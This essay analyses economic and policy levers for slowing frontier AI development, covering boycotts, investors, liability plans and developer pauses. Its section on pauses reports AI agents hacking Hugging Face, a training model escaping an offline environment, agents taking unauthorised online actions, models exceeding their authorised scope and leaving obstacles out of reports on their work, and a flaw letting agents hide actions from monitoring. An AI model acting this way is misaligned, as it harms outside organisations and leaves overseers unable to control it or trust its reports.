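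Ball warns that a fixed computing threshold will apply to more small firms over time as training becomes cheaper. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says that differing state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group would benefit from fewer state rules, but the GDPR studies make his claim plausible.

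Training a frontier model already costs so much that another $20 million for paperwork is unlikely to determine which companies can compete. Waiting for permission could matter more, because a start-up with nothing else to sell might run out of money during a seven-month delay that OpenAI could survive. A licensing system strong enough to discourage frontier developers could therefore eliminate their smaller rivals first.

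A rule that keeps out newcomers can make building general models more profitable for existing developers, which would partly defeat its purpose. Suppose a rule costs a frontier developer $0.05 billion but keeps out a newcomer that would have taken 5% of its $12 billion revenue. The developer keeps $0.6 billion in revenue that it would otherwise have lost. The race might be safer with fewer companies, but models of competition between developers give conflicting results on this. A government could avoid giving incumbents this advantage by making the conditions more demanding as a company's spending grows, as the FRONTIER Act does in part, and by helping small developers pay for their tests.

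## Customers, investors and narrower products

Customers and investors can put pressure on a developer without waiting for legislation. Customers affect R, the developer's expected revenue, and investors affect C, the cost of training. Governments and charities can also pay for narrow models, so that a developer gives up less by building them instead of a general model.

### Boycotts

The best-documented boycott of a frontier developer is QuitGPT, which young American activists started in late January 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting President Trump. The activists objected to these donations and to the immigration agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen résumés, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. OpenAI could have addressed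 both complaints and still built the same models.

The campaign grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the military's classified networks hours after the government had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing similar terms. On 28 February, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, compared with a usual daily change of 9%, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. Downloads fell by 13%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*

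The organisers soon claimed 2.5 million participants, including people who had only promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott (FOX 4, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*). If all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or 1.2% of its run rate in late 2026. If only 8.5% had been paying, the share among ChatGPT users generally, the loss would have been about $51 million, or 0.1%.

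A commenter in the forum discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* pointed out that quitting the free version of ChatGPT may save OpenAI money on computing, though it may also make investors lose confidence.

Many of the customers who left ChatGPT seem to have switched to another frontier developer. Claude overtook ChatGPT in the App Store during the boycott, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026). ChatGPT still had about 250 million daily mobile users worldwide, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*. A boycott of one company can reward a rival whose conduct customers prefer, but it barely changes what the industry earns from general models unless customers stop using them altogether.

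### What large buyers ask for

Businesses have more bargaining power than individuals, but they mostly use it to protect themselves. thezvi mentions data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model when explaining the company's weak third quarter. A bank has good reason to care who stores its data, but much less reason to pay extra to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

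Governments could set conditions on behalf of those people, but in the clearest case so far, the US government opposed a developer's restrictions. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wouldn't allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk. A court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but an appeals court upheld a separate designation in September.

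Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Any loss is hard to see in its sales. The number of customers paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to over 11,900, and none of them provides more than a tenth of its revenue, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, but losing its largest government customer didn't threaten the company.

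The sums were small. OpenAI's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, about a day and a half of its revenue at the late 2026 rate. In August 2025 both companies had offered federal agencies a year's use of their models for $1, which suggests they wanted something other than the government's money.

A government that wanted safer models could limit its purchases to developers that passed independent tests. To have much effect, the condition would have to cover everything the developer sold. Otherwise, the developer could make a special version for the government and keep selling its usual models to everyone else.

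### How European supermarkets rejected genetically modified food

Buyers have stopped a technology before. In 1996, British supermarkets began selling a tomato purée made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cheaper than the ordinary kind and popular. Then newspapers and campaigners turned against GM food. In 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and within about two years the other large British chains had done so or promised to. Several chains in continental Europe did the same.

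Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and about 175 million in 2013, according to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes these crops. The European Union accounted for about 148,000 hectares in 2013, less than 0.1 per cent of the total, mostly in Spain.

Research shrank too. A 2003 review for the European Commission by Karine Lheureux and colleagues found that applications for field trials had fallen by 76% since 1998. In its survey, 39% of the companies and institutes that responded had cancelled GM projects. In 2012 the chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina, saying that too many Europeans rejected the technology.

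The supermarkets weren't the only cause, because European governments also stopped approving new GM crops from 1998 to 2004. The effect of buyers is clearer in an American case. US regulators had approved Monsanto's insect-resistant potato, and farmers were growing it. But McDonald's and other large buyers told their suppliers they didn't want it, and Monsanto withdrew it in 2001.

In *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004), the sociologist Rachel Schurman attributes much of the success of the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) food to the structure of the food industry. A few chains sold most of the food and competed for shoppers' trust, so once one had dropped GM ingredients, the others had reason to follow. Dropping them also cost the chains little, because shoppers got little extra from GM soya. Most of the benefit went to farmers and seed companies.

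AI differs on both points. A business that gives up general models itself loses the benefit, while its competitors keep it. The cloud companies that sell developers' models to businesses are the closest equivalent to supermarkets, and they have a financial stake in the product. Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic at its listing price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

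Even the refusal of GM food had limits. European farmers kept feeding their animals imported GM soya, because shops didn't have to label the meat. Much of the work on GM crops continued in the Americas. If AI followed the same pattern, companies might keep general models out of the products customers see but still use them in work that customers don't see.

### Investors and lenders

Suppose the developer in the first example raises the $10 billion cost of training from investors and two years later has a model worth $13.5 billion to it. If investors want 10% a year, it owes them $12.1 billion and gains $1.4 billion. If they want 20%, it owes $14.4 billion and loses $0.9 billion. The project is worthwhile only if investors want less than about 16%.

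*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's share filing was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and new laws that would hurt the company. An investor with shares in several developers therefore has more reason to worry about one company's carelessness than that company does.

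None of this put off many buyers. American share prices rose on the day of the filing, though one analyst thought investors might want a higher return from AI companies in the near term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*. Anthropic sold its shares for $83, above the $70 to $78 it had planned, and they closed 17% higher on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

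Investors had earlier lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value, from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.2–1.3 trillion in November. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* links these cuts to a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares and doesn't mention safety.

Counting only shares already issued, Anthropic was still worth more than in May, about $1.1 trillion compared with $965 billion. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) recounts that between the two valuations, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's revenue grew so much over the same months that it could have hidden a modest discount by investors for safety concerns, though a large discount would be harder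 to miss.

Investors have reacted much more visibly to signs that a company is falling behind. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in an advertisement and seemed weaker than ChatGPT. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a better chatbot first, analysts could rate Anthropic lower for being slow and too safe. Shareholders would then be punishing the caution that supporters of incentive levers want.

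Lenders have more power than their small share of developers' funding suggests. The Business Times points out that they can negotiate reporting duties, vetoes and events that trigger early repayment. They could in principle also make a loan conditional on safety audits, but they usually care about getting repaid. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, just below investment grade, and its riskier debt yields about 8.5%. An extra percentage point of interest on $100 billion of debt would cost a developer $1 billion a year, a little over 1% of Anthropic's run rate.

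Some disasters are also too large for investors to price. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would do equally badly if its AI killed everyone. Every other investment would do just as badly, so this risk gives investors no financial reason to choose a different one.

Investors who object to a company on moral grounds could sell their shares, but others would buy them. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimate that ethical investors are too small a part of the market for such sales to change companies' investment decisions. They recommend that these investors keep their shares and use their votes.

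That advice is hard to follow at frontier developers. Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust elects four of its seven directors. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg casts about 61% of the votes, all ten shareholder proposals failed in May 2026. Shareholders did better at Apple, where 37.5% of votes in 2024 supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI, though a report wouldn't have limited what Apple could build.

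The founders' control also protects them from shareholders who want the company to move faster. When Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic's financing agreements could also create pressure to release. Because so many of its computing costs are fixed, the company could default on those agreements if growth slowed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

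Cutting off new investment might also take a while to affect developers that already hold large cash reserves. After its listing, Anthropic had roughly $200 billion, and only about $70 billion of its commitments fell due within a year. Part of the new money came from Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, which make or design AI chips. These companies profit when developers buy computing, so they may keep investing after others have lost interest.

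### Making models interchangeable

The forum post *Idea to reduce investment in large training runs* suggests making developers less profitable by helping their customers switch. It argues that investors will pay for OpenAI's large training runs only if OpenAI can charge more than the cost of computing. It can do that if its models are uniquely good or if customers find it hard to switch. Free software that lets programmers replace one company's model with another's would remove that difficulty, so developers would have to compete more on price and investors would expect less profit.

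Such software already exists, and the post recommends publicising and improving one library, litellm. This is one of the easiest proposals to carry out, since it needs no law and a few volunteers could do the work.

The drawback is that lower prices encourage people to use more AI. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million tokens that cost it $4 to process, and sells a billion such batches a year. Its profit is $6 billion. If competition cuts the price to $5 and use doubles, its profit falls to $2 billion. The developer then has less reason to train the next model, but any harm that depends on use could double. The author expects the extra adoption to be small, but The Paypers reports that OpenAI told investors usage rose after it cut the prices of its cheaper models.

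Easy switching could also make a lead over rivals more valuable. Suppose a rival has 100 customers when a developer overtakes it. If switching is difficult, perhaps 20 of them move and stay for three years, which gives the developer 720 customer-months. If switching is easy, 80 move but leave again when the rival catches up, which gives the developer 480 customer-months if its lead lasts six months and 960 if it lasts a year. Easy switching therefore reduces the reward for getting ahead only if leads are short, which in this example means less than nine months.

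A developer whose customers can leave at any time is also under pressure to keep improving its models. HeadTopics' *Anthropic's Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant's Worst Enemy—Itself* suggests that without striking new capabilities, customers could move to cheaper models. If a better model is the only remaining way to earn a profit, developers that can still raise money may train better models sooner. The proposal works best if investors stop funding developers before that happens.

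### Making narrow models pay

One general model can serve many small markets. Suppose the $12 billion of revenue in the first example comes from 1,000 kinds of task. The 100 largest bring in $40 million each, and the other 900 bring in about $9 million each. If a narrow model costs $20 million to build and run, narrow models for the 100 largest tasks would make a total profit of $2 billion. A narrow model for any of the other 900 would lose money, but a general model can do those tasks at little extra cost.

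The developer gains $3.5 billion from the general model, so it prefers to build that. If a government paid the full $20 million cost of each of the 100 narrow models, the developer's gain from them would rise to $4 billion. But a developer with enough money, chips and engineers would take the subsidy and build the general model too.

Paying other companies to build the narrow models might work better. If they took all the business in the 100 largest tasks, the general model's revenue would fall by $4 billion and it would lose $0.5 billion. (The frontier developer could fight back by cutting its prices, since it would rather sell cheaply than not at all.)

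The payment could be a grant, which funds work in advance, a prize, which rewards only success, or a purchase commitment, which guarantees a market. In 2007, donors promised $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, so that manufacturers could build factories knowing that someone would pay. A government could similarly promise to buy a model that reliably finds tumours on scans.

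Sponsors would have to specify the method as well as the result, because a prize for a new antibiotic could otherwise go to someone who used a general model to find it. Narrow products can also depend on general models, since companies often train small, specialised models on the output of larger ones. Subsidising those products would create another market for general models.

### Aguirre's plan

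The fullest plan for steering companies towards narrower products comes from Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine three properties:

- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight.
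- **Generality:** it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for, and learn new ones.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must do so across many tasks.

The conditions become stricter as a system combines more of these properties.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
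| Strong in one, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the risk |
| Strong in two, such as MuZero, which taught itself several games | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
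| Above a limit on computing | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the limit | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. Aguirre would set the computing limits at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running the model.

He expects regulation to take years, so he would begin with liability. Anyone who built or ran a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, and victims could collect from any company involved. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, face criminal charges. A judge could order a dangerous project to stop.

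A company could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe, or that the system used less than a tenth of the computing limits. Ordinary fault-based liability would then apply. "Passive" means the system can do very little without direct human control, even after modest modification.

These exemptions leave developers a profitable alternative, so less liability is needed to change their decisions. If a passive version of the model in the first example would gain the developer $1.5 billion, just over $2 billion in extra expected damages would be enough to change its decision, instead of more than $3.5 billion.

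Like Grace, Aguirre argues that narrower systems could provide many of the benefits people hope to get from more general ones. AlphaFold, one such system, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback. He also wants public money for safer alternatives, including a national programme for using AI in science, and software that engineers can mathematically prove is secure.

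The plan depends on officials identifying which systems have which properties, and Aguirre's own notes show how difficult this is. Driving a car reliably takes a lot of general knowledge about the world, even though it seems to be a narrow task. A developer could use half its computing for general training and the other half to make the model excellent at a few tasks, and officials would have to decide whether the result was narrow. Aguirre would also put an expert virology model in a stricter category, even if it was narrow and passive.

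The exemption based on computing is easier to check, but it would cover more capable models over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two and a half years, which would bring it down to the exemption threshold unless officials lowered it.

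Autonomy may be the hardest property to control. Aguirre concedes that an extremely capable general model may be easy to turn into an autonomous one, and suggests training models that plan badly or refuse questions about what to do. But customers increasingly pay for models that act on their own. Much of Anthropic's growth has come from Claude Code, which writes and edits software with little supervision. By late 2026, the best agents probably met all three of Aguirre's definitions, so the strict liability he proposes would apply to products that frontier developers already sell. Replacing those products with passive ones would mean giving up some of the developers' fastest-growing revenue.

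## When AI developers have held back

Between August and November 2026, frontier developers disclosed at least six delays to training or release. The companies made each decision themselves, so their reasons are some evidence of which incentives already work.

| What the developer held back | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of models it planned to release | Two weeks | To improve security, monitoring and alignment |
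| Anthropic: external cybersecurity tests and some training | Several weeks | Its models had taken unauthorised actions online |
| Meta: launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a replacement nearly two months later | The model didn't stay within its instructions reliably enough |
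| Anthropic: first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | To meet a higher standard of safety |

### The summer pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run didn't resume until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

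OpenAI had another reason to slow down besides the attack. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development at that level while it worked on safeguards. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Axios reports that Sam Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training.

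California can penalise a developer for breaking its published safety plan, but the penalty is too small to explain a two-week pause. The loss of trust from breaking that promise weeks after hacking another company would probably have hurt OpenAI more. The government doesn't seem to have ordered the delay to Astra either. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

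OpenAI also had a commercial reason to improve its security. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of AI for defending against hackers as a critical source of revenue. Customers may hesitate to buy protection from a company whose own agents attack outsiders. OpenAI (2026) says the model involved in the attack was a research prototype it had never meant to release, so shutting it down cost the company no future sales.

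Astra went on sale in September, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Some costs of the new safeguards will continue after the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity adds about 20% to the computing that activity uses.

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had also paused some AI training. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the pause to unauthorised actions that AI agents took on the internet from testing environments. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026), the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. The pause therefore came after a practical failure, as OpenAI's did.

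Meta's case is harder to judge. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that in September Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of a Muse model while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. The safety concerns may have been sincere, but the delay also gave him an argument for leaving such decisions to companies.

### OpenAI's September pause and the cancelled model

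On 20 September an OpenAI model in training found a way out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October, so outsiders may have thought for three weeks that the pause was still in force.

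During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its systems. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still connected its training environment to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models on a saved copy of the web.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, outside groups that study AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity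 by its agents. Some of those organisations might sue, so OpenAI's legal exposure was growing while it repaired its systems.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These safety problems also make the product worse. A business won't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and gives a poor account of what it did, so even a developer that cared only about revenue might have held this model back.

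The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November at a price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI restricted its help with hacking more tightly, which made it less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. But in OpenAI's tests, its reports on its own work more often left out obstacles it had met, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly for a similar reason. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round its rules. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals and said it was investigating the omissions.

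OpenAI may have found GPT-6.2 safer overall than the model it had cancelled. A second cancellation may also have been too expensive. OpenAI's sales barely grew in October and November. People familiar with the sales blamed GPT-6.2 for much of the weak growth, but that model wasn't available for most of those two months, so the missing update may have contributed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the launch, acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. Developers normally have little reason to say this publicly, though doing so may reassure governments and cautious customers.

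### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's most recent delay is the best candidate for restraint out of conviction. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

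Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects, having already moved dozens. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

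But Anthropic has a financial interest in better security too, since a rival with stolen weights could compete without paying for the training. The delay also doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Any loss of revenue will come later, when the next model might otherwise have been on sale.

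In April, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was too good at finding software flaws. In June, days after confidentially filing to sell shares, it called for a way to coordinate a global pause. Scientific American reports that sceptics saw such statements as business strategy. That explanation fits the November delay less well, because Anthropic announced the delay after its shares had gone on sale, but a reputation for caution could still help it with regulators and customers.

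Developers also sometimes pause internal use of a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited use by the company's staff, in ways its tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, designed new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. An unreliable model is a nuisance to the engineers using it, so OpenAI did not need outside pressure to pause.

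### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change suggests that Anthropic's fear of falling behind, which is part of S in the developer's sum, had become stronger than its wish to keep the promise.

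Anthropic nevertheless paused some training six months later, and OpenAI slowed down in line with its policy. A written promise therefore isn't necessary for a short pause, though it may have helped in OpenAI's case.

Other developers had already made their safeguards depend on their rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research institute GovAI, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 measured a model's risk partly against competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

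OpenAI's framework, for example, lets it reduce its safeguards if another company's model has similarly dangerous abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. Meta's framework is looser. It treats a model as critically dangerous only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a similar model from a competitor could take Meta's model out of that category.

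Such rules have a sensible rationale, since protecting a model may prevent little harm if criminals can already design a weapon with an unprotected model that is at least as capable. But Williams and colleagues point out that a developer applying them must know how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are. Developers find it hard to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it still hadn't determined whether the model had passed one of the company's danger thresholds.

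The argument also fails for accidents, which become more common as more people use models with weak safeguards. Suppose weak safeguards lead to two serious accidents a year per million users and strong safeguards lead to one. A developer with 100 million users that copied its rival's weak safeguards would cause 100 more accidents a year, however many the rival was already causing.

Small concessions can also accumulate. If each new model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already on sale, ten such steps raise the danger by 63%. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other company would prevent this if OpenAI judged the other company's safeguards correctly.

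These policies give governments a reason to focus on the least careful developer. If governments made that company improve its safeguards, its competitors would also lose the excuse their policies give them to weaken their own.

### Products withheld from Europe

Legal uncertainty has more often delayed the release of AI products in one region than slowed their development. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the European Union until July. Ireland's privacy regulator had said in June that Google hadn't given it enough information.

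In June 2024 Meta put off the European launch of its AI assistant after the same regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. It launched a limited version there in March 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from Europe because regulation there was too unpredictable. It released them elsewhere two months later.

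Apple blamed EU competition law when it postponed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, where they reached iPhones about five months later than in the US. Apple wasn't a frontier developer, but its case shows that laws that aren't about AI can also delay AI releases.

A company's explanation for such a delay isn't always reliable. Meta was campaigning for looser European rules, and withholding a product from European customers helped it argue that the rules were harmful. Meta may have had other reasons too, such as unfinished work.

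Meta kept training and releasing models throughout. The regulator's request kept Europeans' posts out of the training data for a while, but Meta had plenty of other data. The developer in the first example would gain by building its model even if it could never sell it in the EU. Missing nine months of sales there would cost it only $0.9 billion.

American law can also restrict sales abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to CFR. Anthropic still planned to start training its next model that November.

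### Why the causes are hard to separate

A security failure damages a developer's reputation and gives victims a reason to sue. It also strengthens the case of employees who already wanted to slow down. When OpenAI paused in September, it was dealing with a new escape and the aftermath of the summer's attack, while senators were considering making developers liable for such incidents. Anthropic's November delay came after months of incidents across the industry, though it didn't follow a particular one.

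Companies also choose which delays to disclose. A developer can earn goodwill by announcing a pause, but one that considered pausing and decided against it has no reason to say so. The known cases therefore can't show how often safety concerns cause delays.

The delays were also short. If a month's delay costs the developer $0.5 billion, as in the earlier example, two weeks would cost about $0.2 billion, roughly 7% of what it would gain by building, and six weeks about $0.7 billion, roughly 20%. The real cost would be higher if customers moved to a rival in the meantime, and lower if the developer found other profitable work for its chips.

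Developers have therefore shown that they will sometimes give up a modest part of their expected gains, but an incentive lever meant to stop a general model would have to make them give up all of them. Anthropic's revenue kept growing through both of its delays, and investors were still willing to fund OpenAI. A developer that stopped for a year while its rivals kept releasing better models would provide much stronger evidence, but none has done so.

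## Displacement to rivals, other countries and internal use

If a developer stopped for a year, others could take the customers, engineers and chips it gave up. Displacement is when discouraged activity moves to another developer, another country or a less visible form. Suppose a measure cuts risky work by 10 units in one place, and the same work grows by 3 units elsewhere. If the work is equally dangerous in both places, the total danger falls by 7 units. If it is twice as dangerous elsewhere, the total falls by 4, and if it is more than about 3.3 times as dangerous, the total rises.

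Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined the results of many economic models in 2014 and found that, on average, about 14% of the emissions a country avoided would reappear abroad. The figure for AI could be much higher because AI developers, unlike steelmakers, gain from being first.

### Another company under the same law

When a law applies to every developer in a country, there is little reason to move work from one to another. Measures that affect only some companies are easier to escape. For example, the boycott of ChatGPT sent customers to Claude, and a lawsuit against one developer does not raise its rivals' costs.

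Engineers can change employers quickly, especially in California, where courts refuse to enforce most noncompete agreements. Chips are also easy to reassign. If a developer gives up $10 billion of computing capacity, the supplier will look for another customer and may have to lower its price, which would make training cheaper for rivals. A tax on all training would apply to the new customer too, but damages awarded against the first developer would not.

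### How far behind the followers are

A frontier developer would be slow to move abroad because it needs huge data centres. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, but American companies design most of them and the US government restricts their export. A developer could still avoid a tax on American data centres by renting computing power in a friendly country. Taxes on sales to Americans and lawsuits by American victims would be harder to avoid.

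Foreign rivals wouldn't have to move. The strongest are Chinese, and most of them publish their models' weights, so how far Chinese models lag behind the frontier is closely related to how far open-weight models do. The research group Epoch AI measures both lags with an index that combines many tests, and its *Open-weight models* adds a separate estimate for hacking. Government testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have made their own comparisons.

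| Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones at hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI, July 2026 |
| The best open-weight model behind closed ones at hacking | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
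| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | About 8 | CAISI, April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 behind the American model it matched overall | About 6 | CAISI, July 2026 |

AISI's range was narrower than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch's October figure suggests the gap in hacking ability hasn't kept closing, though the two organisations use different tests.

Results on single tests can make followers look closer than they are. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten two leading American models at one kind of programming. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers then found it far behind the best American models at hacking. By late November, people in China were worried about falling behind, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the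 gap could grow to as much as nine months.

The table also uses public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

### Whether followers would slow down too

Developers that are behind save time by copying the leaders. They can train on a better model's answers, which is called distillation, and buy training data for much less once the leaders have finished with it. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese developers. Past trends suggest that this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, but distillation reduces that lead by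 about 6.5 months.

These figures also give a rough idea of how a tax on computing might affect the American lead. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months. If a tax halved the computing American developers used for training, they would lose about three months of a seven-month lead. If it cut their computing by three-quarters, they would lose nearly all of it.

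If American developers stopped completely, the effect on their lead would depend on how much Chinese developers rely on copying their models. Suppose the American developers were seven months ahead and stopped for a year. If the Chinese developers continued at full speed, they would finish the year five months ahead. If having no new American models to copy halved their speed, they would still be a month behind. Copying can help a follower catch up with the leader's models but not surpass them.

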